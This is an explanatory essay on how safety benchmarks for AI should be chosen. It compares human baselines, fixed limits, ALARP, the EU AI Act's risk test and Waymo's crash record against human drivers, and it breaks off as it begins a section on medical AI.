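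Courts use a competent human as the benchmark in negligence cases. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes a set of European principles under which the standard is the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances, with the expertise expected of them. This standard applies to conduct in a particular situation, so a machine with an excellent overall record can still fail it by making a mistake that no careful person would make. UN and EU rules on automated driving also use human performance as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

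Medical researchers use a higher standard of comparison. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, generally requires them to test a new treatment against the best proven one.

Many engineers want driverless cars to achieve a "positive risk balance", but they don't always make clear what the cars should be compared with. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) takes the term to mean statistically better performance than human driving, while *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes it to mean less risk than a "state of the art" vehicle with a human driver. A new car with automatic braking crashes less than the average car on the road, so a driverless car could meet the first standard but not the stricter second one.

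### Limits that ignore what the product replaces

MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the age at which people are least likely to die. The European rail standard EN 50126 puts the natural death rate of children aged 5 to 15 at 2 in 10,000 a year, and lets a new technical system add at most a twentieth of that:

*R* ≤ 0.05 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The twentieth reflects an assumption that about 20 such systems endanger each person.

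About 5 people per 100,000 now die on South Korea's roads each year, down from the 8.5 in Liu and colleagues' study, so human driving there causes about five times as many deaths as the MEM limit allows. Self-driving cars that halved the death rate to 2.5 per 100,000 would still exceed the limit. A regulator who applied MEM strictly would reject them, and the death rate would stay at about 5 per 100,000.

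In aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This fixed limit began as a comparison. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the existing risk among them:

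10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It also does not cover a system that works as specified when the specification is wrong. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no recorded commercial crash was caused by a failure in software certified under the aviation standard. But MCAS, the software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did what its designers had specified, so it may not count as a software failure.

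### Weighing the cost of more safety

Under ALARP, a company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. The $3 check on the advice service fails a cost-benefit test because it prevents only $2 of harm. But if "grossly more" means more than three times as much, ALARP requires the check, because the company must spend up to $6 to prevent that harm. No single multiple applies everywhere, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some risk managers raise it as the risk grows.

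*Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (Jack, 2017) explains that British railways apply the test to how much a measure changes total risk, rather than to how worried the public is. A measure therefore gets no credit for reassuring passengers if it doesn't prevent injuries.

ALARP, the rule that risks must be made as low as reasonably practicable, may suit new technologies badly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that it can be too strict, because a company may have to reduce a risk that is already acceptable, and too lax, because there may be no practicable way to make an immature technology acceptably safe. To guard against excessive laxity, British regulators normally treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce.

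A cost-benefit test can also apply to the whole product. The advice service does $4 of harm per case on average (2% of $200), so it passes if the advice is worth more than $4 plus the cost of providing it. None of the other benchmarks in the table depends on how useful the product is.

### The EU AI Act's test

The EU AI Act doesn't adopt any of these benchmarks. Article 9, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system before sale against "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. The Article doesn't set a threshold, specify who judges the risk, or mention the risk from whatever the system would replace.

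The wording changed as the law went through the EU's institutions:

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's version, 2023 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| How far to reduce them by design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
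| What remains | Judged acceptable | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Judged acceptable |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against safety measures | Not mentioned |

Writing before the AI Act was final, Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Commission's proposal to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, because a company can always add one more safeguard. They pointed to medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that had treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and device makers then had to reduce risks without considering cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

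Fraser and Bello y Villarino took the case for the stricter wording seriously. It discourages companies from putting savings ahead of safety, and engineers have no special authority to weigh other people's rights against their employer's costs. But risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and for medical devices it stopped at the "state of the art", which in effect meant good industry practice. They feared that the largest AI companies would define good practice to suit themselves. Google had already said that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted to compete with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

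The final text is ambiguous about cost. An expensive safeguard can still be feasible, so "technically feasible", read literally, lets providers consider cost no more than "possible" did. But the Article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed that limit. Lawyers disagree about whether "acceptable" lets a provider weigh costs, or the system's usefulness, against the remaining risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable" using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

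Standards bodies won't set the acceptable level of harm either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could compare its hiring program with the average recruiter while a competitor compared a similar program with the best recruiter. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, described a similar weakness in the colour-coded charts that railways use to classify risks, where the people who draw up a chart choose its values.

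### Error rates and total errors

The advice service makes fewer errors per case than human advisers, but it may attract far more cases. Suppose human advisers used to handle 100,000 cases a year and made 3,000 errors, and the service now handles 1,000,000 a year and makes 20,000. The number of errors has risen more than sixfold even though the error rate has fallen by a third.

Whether this is worse depends on what would otherwise have happened in the extra 900,000 cases. If those users would have done nothing and come to no harm, the service has added 17,000 errors. If they would have decided on their own and erred in a share *u* of cases, there would have been 3,000 + 900,000*u* errors without the service. That is more than the 20,000 errors with the service if *u* is above about 1.9%. People without advice probably err more often than professional advisers. If they err in 10% of cases,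 the service has cut the total from 93,000 errors to 20,000.

The figures look different again when calculated per person. If the extra cases come from the same 100,000 people, who now ask for advice ten times a year instead of once, each of them gets bad advice about once every five years instead of once every 33. MEM limits each person's yearly risk, so it accounts for heavier use, unlike a limit on errors per case.

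Rail safety targets are often rates. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) gives Belgium a reference value of 72.6 deaths per billion train-kilometres among people on railway premises without permission, with serious injuries counted as fractions of a death. That is about 7 deaths a year if trains travel 100 million kilometres, and about 15 if they travel twice as far. The higher total may be worth accepting if the extra trains replace car journeys, but the rate doesn't show whether they do.

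### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

Suppose a product has gone through *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours this way, we would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Makers of driverless cars face a milder version of this problem when they try to prove safety with test miles.

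Aircraft makers get around this problem with backup systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning is much weaker for AI, because two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake on the same input.

The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the product stays the same. Testing an advice service on a thousand easy questions shows little about how it handles hard ones, and an update can make the old results irrelevant.

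### Publicly set failure rates

Levy and Perl proposed replacing words such as "acceptable" with a number. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of ordinary disturbances that the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate is no higher than that maximum, using a statistical test that needs no access to the system's inner workings. They compared setting the maximum to setting a speed limit, which implicitly means accepting the accidents that still happen below it.

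To test an image-recognition system, for example, the developer takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the developer records the system's confidence score for its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can use the curve's tail to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. The developer repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

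The method works for modest targets. If the advice service erred in 2% of test cases, the formula that Levy and Perl use for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, would require about 15,000 cases to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 3%. An exact calculation would need only about 900. For their own example, an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl set δ at aviation's one in a billion. The required number of pictures is

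*n* = ln(1/α) / (2*t*²)

where *t* is the margin and 1 − α is the confidence level. With a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a billion pictures a second, the test would take 73 years.

Levy and Perl acknowledged that the inequality is very conservative and presented the braking system as a demonstration, without certifying a real one. They also noted that a language model's scores often don't follow a bell curve when the disturbances are typing errors. The certificate wouldn't cover deliberate attacks or situations outside the tested range. The more useful part of the proposal is that a public authority decides how much failure to accept and engineers measure whether the system meets that limit. Under Article 9 and the draft standard, the provider does both.

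### "No worse than" the baseline

Developers can also make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI developers often have no correct answers to test against, and instead argue that the system is "no worse than baseline". The baseline is often a person or program that nobody has formally certified. One of their examples is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, but an agency can compare the system's scores with those of its own staff. But if the staff favour companies they know, a system that copies their bias will pass the comparison.

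"No worse than" usually means "not worse by more than a small margin", because no study can prove that two error rates are identical. These margins can add up. If each new version is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, an error rate of 3% can reach 5.5% after five versions. Drug researchers call this biocreep. To guard against a similar drift, the EU's rail rules, which Lexploria reproduces, require companies to consider together all the safety-related changes to a part of the railway since its last full assessment. An AI regulator could require developers to compare every version with the original baseline.

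Lee and colleagues also warned that a company building on another company's model may not control updates to that model, so its safety case can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Developers of the most capable general models often argue from marginal risk. The unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) include how to decide which of these models' risks to accept.

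### Should the benchmark tighten as technology improves?

The French rail rule can become stricter without being amended, because each safer system becomes one of the existing systems that a later one must match. This can keep out a useful product. Suppose a second company offers an advice program that errs in 2.5% of cases, which is better than human advisers at 3% but worse than the service already on sale at 2%. If a share *s* of its customers would otherwise have gone to a human adviser, and the rest to the existing service, their error rate without the new program would be 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 + *s* percent. The new program therefore reduces errors if more than half its customers would otherwise have gone to human advisers. A regulator who insisted on 2% would reject it even if all of them would have.

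The regulator would also protect the first company from competition, much as strict rules for new plants protect the owners of old ones. More people would then depend on a single design. But customers may not know which program is safer, and if the new one is cheaper, it may take most of its customers from the better service.

ALARP becomes stricter for a better reason, which is that safeguards get cheaper. When one does, its cost may no longer be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, in which case the company has to add it. If automation cut the price of the advice service's check to $1, even a cost-benefit test would require the check.

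Fixed limits stay the same until someone revises them. The child death rate used to set the MEM limit has fallen to about 1 in 10,000 or less in much of Western Europe, so using current figures would at least halve the limit. In aviation, a constant accident rate means more crashes as traffic grows. In 1997 a White House commission called on the United States to cut its fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

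A comparative benchmark can also become less strict. If human advisers lose practice because most people use an AI service instead, their error rate might rise from 3% to 4%, and a program that errs in 3.5% of cases would then count as an improvement. According to the European Commission, the EU introduced its rail targets partly to keep safety from falling below its existing level in any member state. A regulator could protect AI users in the same way, by measuring how often people err before a system replaces them and never accepting a higher error rate from the system.

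## How much safer than human drivers must driverless cars be?

Police and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, so driverless cars are easier than most AI systems to compare with the people they replace. The best independent comparison so far came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles there with nobody in the driver's seat, while people drove about 222 billion miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

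### What the insurance institute found

Until 2025, companies had to tell the federal government about even trivial contact involving a driverless car, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the crash counts comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

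| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

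We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result, because Waymo had only two crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. For all four areas together, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The injury result is also fairly robust. Seven of the 64 crashes were of unknown severity, and if all seven had injured someone, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about 72% lower.

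The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars may have driven on slower streets. About half of the Waymos that crashed were also empty, so fewer people could be injured.

The institute was more critical of the federal data than of the cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The federal database held 1,692 records for 977 incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues read each report, a method they said would be unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommended keeping one record per crash and requiring companies to report mileage by month and place. In IIHS's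 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the data could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which implies about three of these more serious crashes instead of 58. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

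These are the company's figures, but outsiders can check them against federal crash reports and Waymo's downloadable data. The choice of human baseline makes a big difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.3. They counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

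Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful check, because Waymo makes no such adjustment for them and its cars' airbags fire even when the car is empty. The rate of those crashes was also 82% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier studies, by Waymo's researchers and by insurers, that also found large reductions. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile in these cities is therefore strong, but it doesn't cover other companies' cars.

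### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car between mid-2021 and the end of 2024. At the human rate in the same areas, we would expect 1.1 Waymos to have been in fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

At least three people have since died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then hit him and drove off, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe,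 Arizona* (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). On these accounts, a human driver or rider started each crash.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for the research institute RAND how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death before we can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. As Driverless Future objected, one crash can kill several people, so it is better to count fatal crashes than deaths. This raises the requirement to about 300 million miles.

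Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but two of the three deaths fell within the period its figures cover. With two deaths instead of none, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 580 million miles. However, that method compares Waymos that other people crashed into with a national count of deaths. It is fairer to count every vehicle in a fatal crash, for both humans and Waymo. At the human rate in the insurance institute's data, about six Waymos would have been in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If the two known cases are the only ones, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of doing so well. This suggests the cars are safer, but falls just short of the usual 95% confidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

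In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether driverless cars are safer than people. His view is now too pessimistic about injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but it is still fair about deaths and about companies that don't publish their mileage.

Measuring a small improvement takes much longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles of driving. A contributor to a mailing list on system safety replied, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that such calculations ignore everything known about the car except its mileage. Engineers have some confidence in a car before its release, and the miles add to it. This reply is reasonable if outsiders can inspect the evidence behind the engineers' initial confidence.

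### Which human?

The average human driver is the right baseline for estimating how total injuries change when driverless cars replace a cross-section of ordinary driving. But that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues say it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit. If such drivers account for 2% of miles, the death rate per mile for everyone else is roughly 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 71% of the average. A driverless car would then have to be about 29% safer than the average human driver to match drivers under the limit.

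The standard is higher still if driverless cars are compared with new cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than the latest generation of human-driven cars. So the newest cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car (8 ÷ 10 = 0.8). Adjusting for both sobriety and the newer car, a sober driver in a new car has about 57% of the average risk. A driverless car with 81% fewer injury crashes than average would still have about two-thirds fewer than that driver. These figures mix deaths, claims and injuries, but Waymo's lead is large enough that even considerable error wouldn't eliminate it. A driverless car only 30% safer than average would be more dangerous than a sober driver in a new car.

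Waymo has compared its system's reactions in traffic conflicts with those of a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. There are no public crash rates for taxi drivers either, the drivers robotaxis most directly replace. The right baseline also depends on the trip. For someone leaving a bar, the alternative may be driving home drunk, in which case even the average driver is too strict a standard.

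### Should the cars wait until they are much safer?

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across the 500 scenarios they modeled, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. They attribute the lives saved by releasing the cars earlier partly to the cars improving faster once they are on the road.

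A simpler invented example shows what causes such a result. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after their release.

| Policy | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–20 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release at 10% safer, improve to 75% after ten years | 4,400 | 93,000 | 97,400 |
| Wait ten years, release at 75% safer | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
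| Release at 10% safer, never improve | 4,400 | 12,400 | 16,800 |

The slightly safer cars save few lives in the first decade. Early release still saves more lives overall because, by the time the cars are much safer, they already do a fifth of the driving. Waiting would be better if the cars never improved. It would also be better if an early scandal kept them off the road until year 16, in which case early release would save only about 9,000 lives.

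Experience since 2017 has shown that the danger of a scandal was real, but it gives less support to the assumption that cars improve quickly through public driving. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash in 2018 was enough to end Uber's driverless programme, and one in 2023 was enough to end Cruise's. Waymo's researchers reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, and the company now reports 82% fewer after 271 million. Most of the cars' advantage was therefore there early on, though they may have improved more than these figures suggest, because they have moved into new areas and Waymo has changed its methods.

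Waymo also never had to make the choice Kalra and Groves modelled, because its cars were already far more than 10% safer than average while the fleet was still small. They drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, which at an annual rate is roughly 0.006% of American driving. At that scale, even an 80% reduction in deaths would save about two lives a year. Almost all the harm from delay today therefore comes from slowing the cars' later spread.

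### What the law requires

No major legal standard requires driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, the level people wanted in surveys. The standards differ mainly in which human driver they use for comparison, if any.

| Authority | Test | Human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German ethics commission, 2017 (advisory) | Less harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks" | Human driving overall |
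| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | Careful and competent driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more overall risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations | Comparable manual driving |
| US federal law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
| California | State permits, which officials can suspend if the cars are unsafe | None |
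| Texas and Arizona | The company certifies that its cars can obey traffic law | None |

The German commission thought that an overall reduction in harm could justify releasing driverless cars despite technically unavoidable risks. But it added that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people, so some ways of reducing total harm would still be unacceptable.

The British government deliberately chose a stricter comparison, pointing out that average drivers include tired, distracted and drunk ones. Its standard is harder to measure because nobody keeps a separate crash record for careful and competent drivers. The Act's other condition, safer roads overall, is closer to the German test.

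For cars, buses and lorries, the EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another method. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles, about half the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it met the target. In practice, approval also has to rely on simulations, track tests and audits.

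Like other cars, a driverless car needs no federal approval before it goes on American roads, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States decide whether the cars may operate. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Waymo could therefore satisfy the American rules without publishing any comparison with human drivers, and its competitors mostly don't publish one.

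### Koopman's objection to a single number

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks driverless cars must cause less total harm than human drivers, but that this alone would not make them safe enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagined that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim was a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. He thought the public would reject this and would have good reason to.

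He also imagined robotaxis that never killed their passengers but tripled deaths among pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600, still far below 40,000. But people who couldn't afford the rides would face much more danger than before.

Koopman therefore proposed several conditions, all of which a company must meet. Its cars should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and not shift risk onto an identifiable group. They should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls. They should also not make the whole transport system more dangerous, for example by drawing people away from buses. He saw no reason to hold the cars back for further improvement once they met every condition.

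His examples show that the distribution of harm matters, but they don't show that a city should go back to human drivers whenever the cars fail one condition. In the school-crossing case, the obvious response is to make the cars stop at red lights. If engineers couldn't fix the fault quickly, the city could keep the cars away from schools. Banning them everywhere would bring back 40,000 deaths to prevent 10,000. Rejecting the cars for failing one condition can therefore do more harm than repairing them or restricting where they drive.

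So far there is little sign that Waymo has shifted risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, since its own figures show large reductions for both. The independent evidence is much more limited. Teoh and colleagues found only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists that were serious enough to count. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but with so few cases the true rate could be anything from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

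Koopman also objected to companies dismissing crashes because someone else was to blame. He would ask whether the driverless car could reasonably have avoided the crash. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which then fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's published comparison would leave out such a crash because it covers only surface streets. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, just as police data leave out such crashes for human drivers. If driverless cars provoke more of these no-contact crashes than human drivers do, the comparison won't show it.

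His point about the whole transport system depends on how much extra driving the cars cause. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. For all crashes, the insurance institute's figure implies a break-even point of about three miles. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home replaces no driving. One reader of Koopman's essay replied that new trips also have value, and that few people would accept a 40 mph limit on interstate highways to save lives.

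Critics also point out that cities with Waymos have not become safer. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reported that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. However, Waymo's 37 million miles in the area in 2025 were about 0.4% of the miles people drive there on ordinary roads. If Waymo prevented 80% of the injuries on those miles, that would be about eight a year. Its share of driving is larger within the city, but even five times as many prevented injuries would be fewer than the normal variation from year to year. Robotaxis therefore haven't yet made cities much safer, but these figures don't show that the cars are unsafe.

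### Reactions to robotaxi incidents and to human drivers

In 2025, officials documented Waymos in Austin and Atlanta driving past stopped school buses with flashing lights. Waymo recalled its software that December and reported no collisions in its filing. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix.

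Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. American school transport officials estimate that they do so around 40 million times a school year, or about once every 80,000 miles of driving. Austin's school district counted 19 violations by Waymos in the first three months of the 2025 school year. The cars probably drove about 4 million miles in the city during that time, which works out to about one violation every 200,000 miles. The two counts use different methods, and Waymos may meet school buses more or less often than other drivers do, so the comparison doesn't prove that Waymo was better, but it makes it doubtful that its cars were unusually bad.

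NHTSA still had good reason to investigate, because one fix to the cars' shared software could stop nearly all the violations. The school district also said that few drivers who get one ticket get another, whereas the Waymos kept committing violations after software updates.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal safety investigators opened an inquiry, which they rarely do when a human driver slightly injures a pedestrian. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An independent inquiry can test that claim and examine whether the car should already have been driving more slowly near a school, as Koopman would want.

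Crash rates leave out some problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, lists disruption to emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas. A delayed ambulance can lead to a death that isn't recorded as a crash, so cities have good reason to regulate such disruption separately. After a Waymo killed a popular cat in October 2025, a San Francisco supervisor called for local voters to decide whether to allow the cars at all, which is harder to defend.

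American regulators in these cases generally demanded evidence and repairs but let the cars keep running. That fits the argument that a new technology should face closer scrutiny but not necessarily a lower limit on harm. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and most of those deaths lead to no more than a local police inquiry. After the Tesla crash in San Francisco, police arrested the driver on suspicion of manslaughter, but regulators did not treat the car's ability to reach about 95 mph on a city street as a defect. Four months before the crash, California's governor had vetoed a bill to make new cars warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph.

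## What should medical AI and chatbots be compared with?

Regulators have much better records of harm done by drivers than of harm done by doctors. Estimates of how many Americans die each year from medical errors range from about 22,000 to more than 250,000, partly because researchers have to judge from patients' records whether a death was preventable. Therapists rarely count the harm they do. In a survey of more than 14,000 people in England and Wales who had received psychological treatment, about 5% reported lasting bad effects. Nobody keeps a record of the harm done by web searches or friends' advice.

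The alternative to an AI answer also varies from user to user. Suppose two people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and it tells both to see a doctor within a week when they should go to hospital today. Without the chatbot, the first would have phoned a doctor, who would have sent him to hospital, and the second would have ignored the pain. The wrong answer harms the first person and may help the second, and the developer can rarely tell what a user would otherwise have done.

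### AI and doctors on the same cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 100 cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists at Stanford for written advice. For each case, three doctors rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An AI system made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one that all three considered severely harmful to omit.

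Depending on the system, AI advice contained a severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Systems that searched medical sources before answering generally did better than general-purpose models. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

That 37% probably exaggerates the harm of having no AI. A doctor had found each case hard enough to ask a specialist about, so doing nothing would be more dangerous than for an average complaint. The patients also had a doctor who could have started some treatment while waiting for the specialist's reply.

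A more realistic comparison came from a randomised experiment with 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with conventional references, two with access to the model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but they often left out good advice it had given them, and many AI systems working alone scored higher than they did. If the doctors had adopted every recommendation the model made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's own.

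The doctors' scores combined harmful recommendations with omissions, so they can't be compared directly with the AI systems' severe harm rates of 2.9% to 24.6%. The automated grader also often counted advice as missing if a plan only implied it. The cases were written summaries of mostly non-urgent problems. No patient received the advice, so the experiment measured the quality of the plans, not how many people came to harm.

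### A trial in Kenyan clinics

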